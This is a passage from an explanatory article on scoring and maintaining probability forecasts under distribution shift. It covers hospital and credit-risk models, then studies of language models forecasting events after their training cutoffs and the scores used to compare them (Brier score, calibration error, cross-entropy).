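where $N$ is the number of patients. The fraction $t/(1-t)$ states how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. A doctor who acts at a risk of 10 per cent accepts nine false alarms for each true one, so each false alarm counts one ninth as much. A decision curve plots the net benefit against $t$.

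Net benefit is a rescaled version of the decision costs behind cross-entropy. In the earlier calculation, a missed event cost $1/t$ and a false alarm $1/(1-t)$. If $C(t)$ is the average cost per patient and $\pi$ the base rate, then

$$\text{NB}(t)=\pi-t\,C(t).$$

Cross-entropy adds up $C(t)$ over all thresholds, whereas a decision curve shows each threshold separately. A hospital that roughly knows its threshold can therefore use the curve to ignore errors that matter only at other thresholds.

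Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found no significant difference in net benefit between years at the thresholds of interest. The low alert thresholds help to explain this. At the community hospital, they were 2.4 per cent for delirium and 2.7 per cent for sepsis. A patient with a forecast of 60 per cent and a real risk of 40 per cent is above the threshold on either figure, so miscalibration among high forecasts does not change who gets an alert.

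Before comparing the curves, the researchers equalised the incidence of each condition across years, which would hide some of the harm if a condition became rarer and the model overpredicted it. Low thresholds also give false alarms very little weight. At a threshold of 2.7 per cent, about 36 false sepsis alarms count as much as one missed case. The share of the community hospital's patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9 to 17.2 per cent between 2018 and 2021, while incidence was 1.7 per cent in both years. Even if all 53 extra alerts per thousand patients were false, together they would count as only about one and a half missed cases. Nurses who had to answer nearly 50 per cent more alerts might consider the change more serious. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues warn that too many alerts can make staff less responsive.

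Miscalibration near the threshold changes decisions. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a doctor who suggests a biopsy when the risk of aggressive prostate cancer is at least 10 per cent. If the model overestimates the risk, many patients will have a biopsy they don't need.

### Nine years of loans under four policies

Lenders use the probability of default to set interest rates as well as to accept or refuse applicants, so the level of the forecast matters. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) followed a loan default model year by year from 2010 to 2018. Their data contained about 1.35 million loans issued from 2007 onwards, of which 20 per cent defaulted. They trained the first model on loans issued before 2010.

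They compared four ways of maintaining the model. The first left it unchanged. The second recalibrated it every year by isotonic regression on the previous year's loans, and the third retrained it every year on the previous three years. The fourth retrained or recalibrated it only when the inputs had changed enough. Rahman and Tabassum charged five units for each retraining and one for each recalibration. The scores are averages over the nine years.

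| Policy | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.1468 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.1449 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.1400 | 45 |
| Update after large changes | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.1429 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration achieved 87 per cent of the ECE improvement from yearly retraining, at a fifth of the cost. It achieved only 28 per cent of the Brier score improvement, because recalibration cannot make a model better at telling good borrowers from bad ones. Selective updating had a worse ECE than yearly recalibration but a better Brier score. A lender choosing between the two by ECE alone would have picked yearly recalibration and missed the gain from occasional retraining.

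Rahman and Tabassum focused mainly on stability, which they measured by the average yearly change in AUC and ECE. Yearly recalibration made the scores less stable than no updates, and selective updating made them the most stable. They suggest that isotonic regression overreacted to noise in each year's loans. Another possible cause is that recalibration applies last year's default rate to this year's borrowers, so its error depends on how much the rate has changed since then. With only nine years of data, the uncertainty ranges for all four policies overlap. The selective policy also had an advantage because the researchers chose its thresholds by comparing 23 variants over the same nine years.

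### A credit audit that used the answers

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on loans issued in 2013 by the American lender LendingClub and tested them on loans from 2016. The recorded default rate had risen from 15.6 to 23.3 per cent. AUC was slightly higher on the 2016 loans than on held-out loans from 2013, but ECE on the 2016 loans was between 0.071 and 0.081. Adjusting only the intercept reduced ECE to between 0.005 and 0.029.

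The lender could not have made this correction in 2016, because Shoeibi and colleagues chose the intercept that made the average forecast equal the actual default rate of the 2016 loans, which nobody knew when the lender issued them. They present the correction as a diagnosis, not a method for lenders to use. If changing the intercept removes most of the error, a lender has reason to try a practical recalibration before building a new model. The researchers also trained new models on part of the 2016 data and compared them with the old ones on the rest. The new models' AUC was higher by less than 0.02, so retraining would have gained little.

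The models' Brier scores rose by between 0.047 and 0.049, about as much as the score for always forecasting the actual default rate, which rose by 0.047, from 0.132 in 2013 to 0.179 in 2016. Without that benchmark, the lender could have reached a different conclusion, because the models' scores rose by more than a third, which looks like a serious decline in performance. Dividing each model's score by the benchmark gives a fairer comparison.

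| Model | Brier score, 2013 | Brier score, 2016 | Normalised, 2013 | Normalised, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.127 | 0.175 | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| Logistic regression | 0.128 | 0.175 | 0.971 | 0.978 |
| Random forest | 0.130 | 0.180 | 0.990 | 1.007 |

Nearly all of the rise came from the higher default rate. The models did perform slightly worse on the normalised scores, which left the random forest slightly worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. By contrast, raw Brier scores improved when Shoeibi and colleagues trained models on debt consolidation loans and tested them on loans for paying off credit cards. The second group defaulted less often, although the models ranked borrowers no better.

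The random forest also shows why an intercept fitted together with a slope can mislead. On the 2016 loans, its intercept was about −0.04, close to the ideal value of 0, but its slope was 0.64. Together, they correct a forecast of 0.156 to 0.246, so the model underestimated a typical borrower's risk by about nine percentage points.

### Waiting for the outcomes

Neither cross-entropy nor ECE can be computed until the outcomes are known, which takes days for kidney injury in hospital but can take three years for a three-year loan. If a shift begins in January 2014, a lender won't have complete outcomes for the first affected loans until January 2017, and will have issued three more years of loans by then.

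Rahman and Tabassum's yearly recalibration does not account for this delay. It uses the outcomes of all the loans issued in one year to correct the forecasts for the next, but a borrower who took out a loan in December has hardly begun to repay it by January. With three-year loans, complete outcomes for loans issued in 2014 would arrive at the end of 2017, so the first forecasts they could correct would be those for 2018.

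Scoring forecasts on only the outcomes known so far can be worse than waiting for the rest. Suppose a lender issues 1,000 three-year loans and correctly forecasts a default probability of 0.15 for each. The 150 defaults are spread evenly over the three years, and 85 borrowers repay in full during the first year. After one year, 50 loans have defaulted, 85 have been repaid and 865 are still open.

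| Treatment of open loans | Apparent default rate | Apparent calibration error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 37% | 0.22 | 0.805 |
| Count them as repaid | 5% | 0.10 | 0.249 |
| Wait three years | 15% | 0 | 0.423 |

The forecasts are right in every row. Leaving out the open loans makes the model appear to underpredict badly. Counting them as repaid makes it appear to overpredict, but also gives it an excellent cross-entropy, which makes this mistake harder to notice.

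This problem may affect the credit audit. The LendingClub data included only loans that had been repaid or had defaulted by some unknown date, and loans from 2016 had less time to do either than loans from 2013. Shoeibi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the rise in the default rate was real. If part of it came from leaving out open loans, the intercept that lowered the ECE would have made the forecasts too high for the full set of borrowers.

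A lender can shorten the wait by forecasting and scoring an earlier event, such as default within the first year. Outcomes are then complete after one year, but they miss any change that affects only later defaults. The lender can also watch the inputs, which are available immediately, but relying on them is risky. EuroSCORE's average prediction rose steadily as patients became older and sicker, while the fall in deaths was visible only in the outcomes.

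Rare outcomes lengthen the delay, because a hospital also has to wait for enough of them to occur. With a mortality rate of 2.8 per cent, a surgical unit that performs 1,000 heart operations a year needs more than three and a half years to record 100 deaths. Pooling data from many hospitals is faster, but it can hide a problem at one of them.

Correcting a model takes further time after a problem is noticed. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, note that EuroSCORE's successor appeared in 2012, some 13 years after the original. Even a new model can be out of date when it is first built. If the risk of an event changes steadily over the five years of data used to build the model, its forecasts match the middle of that period, about two and a half years before the data end. Jenkins and colleagues recommend checking each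 forecast as its outcome arrives and using the results to update the model. Davis and colleagues also advise against updating only on a fixed yearly schedule, because drift can be rapid in some periods and slow in others.

Jenkins and colleagues note that comparing the performance of hospitals requires a fixed standard, which a continually updated model doesn't provide. If EuroSCORE had been updated every year to match the latest mortality, it would have given better forecasts for individual patients, but the ratio of observed to predicted deaths would no longer have shown how much heart surgery had improved.

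A model can also change the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose patients with a forecast of 0.20 receive extra care that prevents a quarter of the events. Then 15 per cent of them have the event, and the model appears to overpredict. As Van Calster and colleagues explain, nobody observes what would have happened without the care. Recalibrating to the new outcomes would lower the forecast to 0.15. If that fell below the threshold for extra care, the patients would stop receiving that care and their risk would return to 0.20. Similarly, lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

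## Language models forecasting events after their training data ends

Hospitals and lenders have to wait for outcomes before they can score a model. Researchers may be able to avoid this wait with large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in words, by asking them about thousands of events that are already over. A model has to forecast the outcome only if the event happened after its *training cutoff*, the date when its developer stopped collecting training text. It may have learned the outcomes of earlier events from that text.

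### Recall before the cutoff, forecasting after it

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models about 470 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. Some questions resolved before all nine models' training cutoffs, and the rest resolved after all of them. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, barely better than the 0.25 that always forecasting 0.5 would score. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the later questions were only slightly harder.

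The timing of the change also suggests recall. Scores worsened sharply at each model's cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, between the two cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although they did about equally well on questions that were new to both. Telling the models to use only what was known before 2023 closed just under half of the gap, so this instruction doesn't make old questions a reliable test of forecasting.

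A hypothetical model illustrates what each score shows. It forecasts events, half of which happen. For events before its training cutoff, the model recalls half of the outcomes, assigns those events probabilities of 0.99 or 0.01, and is right 99 per cent of the time. It assigns the other events 0.8 or 0.2 and is right 80 per cent of the time. For events after the cutoff, it recalls no outcomes and is right 80 per cent of the time on all of them. It may lower its confidence and assign every event 0.8 or 0.2, or it may keep assigning 0.99 or 0.01 to half of them.

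| | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 89.5% | 0.278 | 0.085 | 0 |
| After, hedging | 80% | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0 |
| After, still confident | 80% | 0.715 | 0.178 | 0.095 |

Accuracy falls equally for both models. The hedging model stays calibrated, as forecaster B did when its cases became harder. The confident model's cross-entropy is worse than the 0.693 it would get by always forecasting 0.5, though its Brier score still looks reasonable.

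### Daily Oracle

The longest record of how language models' answers change over time measures only accuracy. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) introduces Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions that language models write from each day's news. Its results cover 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions from January 2020 to December 2024.

Over that period, average accuracy fell from 64.7 to 50.7 per cent on the true-or-false questions and from 58.3 to 51.7 per cent on the multiple-choice ones. These are relative falls of 21.55 and 11.33 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, fell from 81 per cent on true-or-false questions in 2020 to 64 per cent in 2024.

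Accuracy was already declining before the models' cutoffs, perhaps because their training text contained less about recent events. Across the five models with known cutoffs and the two types of question, the decline was faster after the cutoff in six of ten comparisons. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 4 per cent a year before its cutoff and 19 per cent a year after it, but on true-or-false questions its decline slowed from 6 to 2 per cent a year.

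Refusals account for part of the fall. Some models replied that they couldn't predict the future, and Dai, Teehan and Ren counted this as a wrong answer. Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy on true-or-false questions fell to 36 per cent in 2024, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If a refusal were instead scored as a forecast of 0.5, its cross-entropy would be 0.693, far less than the penalty for a confident mistake.

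The researchers also gave models up to five news articles published before the event. Mixtral did better with more recent articles, but Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with old articles than with none. Accuracy still declined over the years. Most models declined even when given the article that contained the answer, though some reached about 90 per cent. Dai, Teehan and Ren attribute this to outdated representations of language inside the models. The questions may also have become harder to read, because in autumn 2024 the researchers changed the models that wrote them.

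More recent models don't always benefit from news either. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions from 2025, with and without news excerpts. With news, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.26 to 0.23 on finance but worsened from 0.24 to 0.27 on entertainment. Each topic had only 25 questions, so chance alone could easily give a calibrated model an ECE of 0.15.

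Some of the scores also can't come from probabilities that agree with the models' answers. GPT-4.1 answered 88 per cent of the geopolitical questions correctly without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, each correct answer would have had a squared error of at most 0.25 and each wrong answer at most 1, so the score could not have exceeded 0.34. The prompt asked for a yes or no and a "confidence", which a model could take to mean either the probability of yes or the probability that its answer was right.

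Daily Oracle's published results stop in 2024, and the models tested are now several generations old. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) covers a shorter but later period. It groups its test questions, drawn from news between May and August 2025, by the month in which they resolved. Accuracy and Brier score worsened gradually from month to month, although the later months had fewer questions.

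### Three thousand questions from a prediction market

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found no such decline. They gave six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, with no other information. About half the questions resolved by the end of 2024, and the rest on or after 30 June 2025. The table gives the models' Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Earlier questions | Later questions |
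|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Always the base rate | 0.233 | 0.216 |

On the later questions, the Claude models beat the base rate by 0.024 to 0.033, a small but statistically significant margin. Every model scored better on the later questions than on the earlier ones, though losing recall should have made the scores worse.

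The Qwen models' scores improved about as much as Claude's, even though their training data ended in October 2023 and the study treats both periods as new to them. The later questions were therefore probably easier to score well on. The rarer answer made up about 37 per cent of the earlier outcomes and 31 or 32 per cent of the later ones, so even the constant forecast improved by 0.017.

The study's appendix splits the Brier score of one Opus model, apparently Opus 4.6, into Murphy's three terms.

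| | Earlier questions | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Uncertainty, which depends only on the questions, fell by more than the score improved. Opus became worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't, but its probabilities matched the observed frequencies better, and these two changes nearly cancelled out. Its advantage over the base rate, resolution minus reliability, fell from 0.025 to 0.022. This looks like the hedging model above. The average correlation between the four Claude models' errors also rose from 0.53 to 0.75, and Li, Li and Cong suggest that the models were hedging in the same way.

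The split can't show that the cutoff caused these changes, because the two periods contain different questions. Chance may also account for some of the difference, since the confidence intervals for reliability overlap, as do those for resolution. The split also provides little information about cross-entropy. A reliability term of 0.012 implies, by the earlier bound, that the calibration part of cross-entropy is at least 0.024, but the actual value could be much higher if a few wrong forecasts were close to 0 or 1.

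The boundary between the periods doesn't match every model's training cutoff. Sonnet 4.6's stated cutoff is January 2026, but about 490 of its 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions resolved before then. The "post-cutoff" label is most reliable for Opus 4.1, whose training data ended in March 2025 and which had the best score on the later questions.

One likely reason the Metaculus questions showed a large jump and these showed almost none is that the outcomes of obscure bets rarely appear in training text. For all four Claude models, the most heavily traded questions were no harder than the least traded ones in the earlier period, but were harder in the later one. Li, Wang and colleagues likewise found a gap between old and new questions of 0.111 for geopolitics but only 0.010 for business, even after telling models to ignore what they knew.

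The market study did not measure how forecasts worsen as more time passes after the cutoff. It treats questions that resolved weeks after a cutoff the same as those that resolved many months after. Li, Li and Cong varied the width of the excluded period around the boundary from 0 to 360 days, and Opus's score on the later questions stayed between 0.180 and 0.195. That counts against a steep decline, but changing the width also changes which questions remain. Newer models now exist, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

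### Forecasts of exactly 0 or 100

Fezzi (2026) tested those two models and two others in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*. She asked each model for the probability, from 0 to 100, that a Phase 3 cancer trial would run to completion. Of the 675 trials, 75.4 per cent ran to completion.

One of the four models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85 per cent of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.185 from forecasting the completion rate for every trial. Platt scaling, fitted on each half of the trials and applied to the other, lowered the Brier score to 0.148 and ECE from 0.219 to 0.024.

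Before recalibration, the Brier score and ECE were almost equal, as we should expect when a forecaster expresses certainty. If every forecast is 0 or 1, a wrong forecast has a squared error of 1 and a right one has a squared error of 0, so the Brier score is the error rate. The gap in each bin is the fraction of its forecasts that are wrong, so ECE is the error rate too.

Cross-entropy would be infinite, because at least about 50 of these completely certain forecasts must have been wrong. The squared errors total about 150, and the hundred or so less extreme forecasts can account for at most 100 of that.

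A simplified example shows how much the cross-entropy score depends on clipping. Suppose DeepSeek answered 100 for two thirds of the trials and 0 for the rest. To match the recalibrated Brier score of 0.148, about 89 per cent of the first group and 48 per cent of the second must have been completed, so a trial given a 0 would have had a roughly even chance of completion.

| | Brier score | Calibration error | Cross-entropy |
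|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.233 | 0.233 | Infinite |
| Clipped at 0.001 | 0.233 | 0.232 | 1.61 |
| Clipped at 0.005 | 0.230 | 0.228 | 1.24 |
| Recalibrated to 0.89 and 0.48 | 0.148 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Always 75.4% | 0.185 | 0 | 0.558 |

The original answers are about a quarter worse than the constant forecast by Brier score, and more than twice as bad by cross-entropy, even with the more generous clipping. The recalibrated forecasts beat the constant on both scores, which shows that DeepSeek's answers contain useful information.

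Asking a model the same question several times and averaging its forecasts would also help. When Fezzi ran the same prompts six times on 150 trials, about a fifth of DeepSeek's forecasts jumped between 0 and 100. Averaging would have turned these into intermediate probabilities, which have finite losses.

The other three models scored better than the constant forecast without recalibration, but this depended on the base rate. Fezzi also scored a subset that excluded trials stopped for reasons other than poor results, which raised the completion rate to 94 per cent. Claude still ranked these trials very well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its Brier score of 0.089 was worse than the constant forecast's 0.057. Platt scaling lowered Claude's score to 0.041.

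These calibration results don't show how the models forecast unseen events. Given a trial's design without its name, the four models returned its exact eight-digit registry number for 43 to 69 per cent of the trials, which they could only have recalled from memory. The full records also revealed part of the answer, because the enrolment figure for a stopped trial counts only the patients who joined before it stopped.

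For a fairer test, Fezzi withheld the enrolment figures and used 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. Claude's AUC fell to 0.72, from 0.90 on the main set with the same figures withheld. GPT-5.5's fell from 0.84 to 0.65 and DeepSeek's from 0.72 to 0.57. The newer trials may have been harder to predict as well as unseen. AUC can't show whether the models became more cautious about them, as Opus seems to have done on Polymarket.

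### Recalibration on another platform

Platt scaling worked for DeepSeek on trials of the same kind as those used to fit it. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested recalibration on later questions and on a different platform. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved between April and July 2025. They then tested both methods on 1,614 questions from the same platforms that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, and on 3,208 from the betting site Kalshi that resolved after August 2025. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B.

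| Method | Same platforms: Brier score | Same platforms: ECE | Kalshi: Brier score | Kalshi: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

Both standard methods lowered ECE on the original platforms and raised it on Kalshi, including for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. With this many Kalshi questions, a calibrated model would have an ECE of only about 0.02, so noise can't explain the rise.

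A difference in base rates seems a more likely explanation than the passage of time. Time is probably not the main cause, because the methods still worked on later questions from the original platforms. On those platforms, 83 per cent of the test questions resolved to "no", so always forecasting 0.17 would have scored 0.141. Platt scaling did no better, which suggests that it mostly shifted the forecasts towards "no". If "yes" was more common on Kalshi, the same correction would have made the forecasts there too low. For example, if 40 per cent of the Kalshi questions resolved to "yes", matching the new base rate would mean multiplying the odds of every recalibrated forecast by 3.3.

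The *Beta-Bernoulli calibrator*, the researchers' own method, can correct similar forecasts differently because it reads the question. This small language model takes the question and the first model's forecast and returns a distribution of possible probabilities. The mean of the distribution is the new forecast, and its width indicates how uncertain that forecast is. Training on outcomes alone amounts to minimising the cross-entropy of the mean, so it can't determine the width, since a narrow and a wide distribution with a mean of 0.6 have the same loss. The researchers therefore also trained the calibrator to match the spread of human forecasts or, for Polymarket questions, the spread of prices over time.

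*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* uses cross-entropy in training but evaluates the forecasts with the Brier score, accuracy, AUC and ECE. Scoring the forecasts with cross-entropy could rank the methods differently. Isotonic regression beat Platt scaling on the Brier score on both sets of questions, but it could come last on cross-entropy, as it did with the older tabular models in *CalArena*.

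### Whether cross-entropy would change the conclusions

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, provide a rare direct comparison of the scores. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, using one of five proper scores as the reward in each run. They tested the resulting models on 965 questions, each with summaries of earlier news, and took five forecasts per question. The table shows four of the six models they compared. It gives cross-entropy, which is their log score with the sign reversed. The last row is calculated from the base rate of 28.5 per cent.

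| Training reward | Cross-entropy | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Score focused on forecasts near 0.5 | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No forecasting training | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Always 28.5% | 0.598 | 0.2038 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each of the first two models did best on the score it was trained on, but the differences are tiny, and Turtel and colleagues note that small differences could change with another training run. Cross-entropy and the Brier score ranked all six models the same way except for the order of these two. ECE ranked the Brier-trained model fourth, but that ranking is not very reliable, because sampling noise alone could produce an ECE of up to about 0.03 on this test.

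The size of an improvement can depend on which score is used. Training with a reward focused on forecasts near 0.5 lowered the Brier score by 7 per cent but cross-entropy by only 1 per cent. That reward does little to improve probabilities near 0 and 1, where cross-entropy penalizes errors most heavily. The researchers also clipped the forecasts at 0.001, which limits the cross-entropy penalty for extreme mistakes.

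ECE and proper scores rank other forecasters differently too. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared models with market prices on 1,367 events that had not yet happened when the models made their forecasts. In the main comparison of five models and the market, the prices had the second-best Brier score, 0.187 to GPT-5's 0.184, but the worst ECE, 0.069. The scores also improved as events drew closer and more news became available. Comparisons between months therefore need to keep the time between forecast and outcome the same, because a change in that interval could look like a change in the model.

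For the Claude models on Polymarket, cross-entropy might lead to the same conclusion as the Brier score or a different one. In the test by Turtel and colleagues, the log-trained model's advantage over the base rate was about 0.039 on the Brier score and 0.084 on cross-entropy. At the same ratio, Opus 4.1's Brier advantage of 0.033 would correspond to about 0.07 on cross-entropy. If 1 per cent of its forecasts gave a probability of 0.001 to what actually happened, those mistakes would add about 0.07 to cross-entropy but only 0.01 to the Brier score. The conclusion therefore depends on how often the models were almost certain and wrong, which an average Brier score doesn't show.

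Newer work still relies mainly on the Brier score. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) uses it to test newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, on questions that close at least 19 months after their stated cutoffs. None of these studies follows one model's cross-entropy month by month after its cutoff. Researchers who have kept their old forecasts could do this without collecting new ones. Fezzi, for example, has released every reply from her four models, so anyone can calculate their cross-entropy and see how much it changes with clipping.
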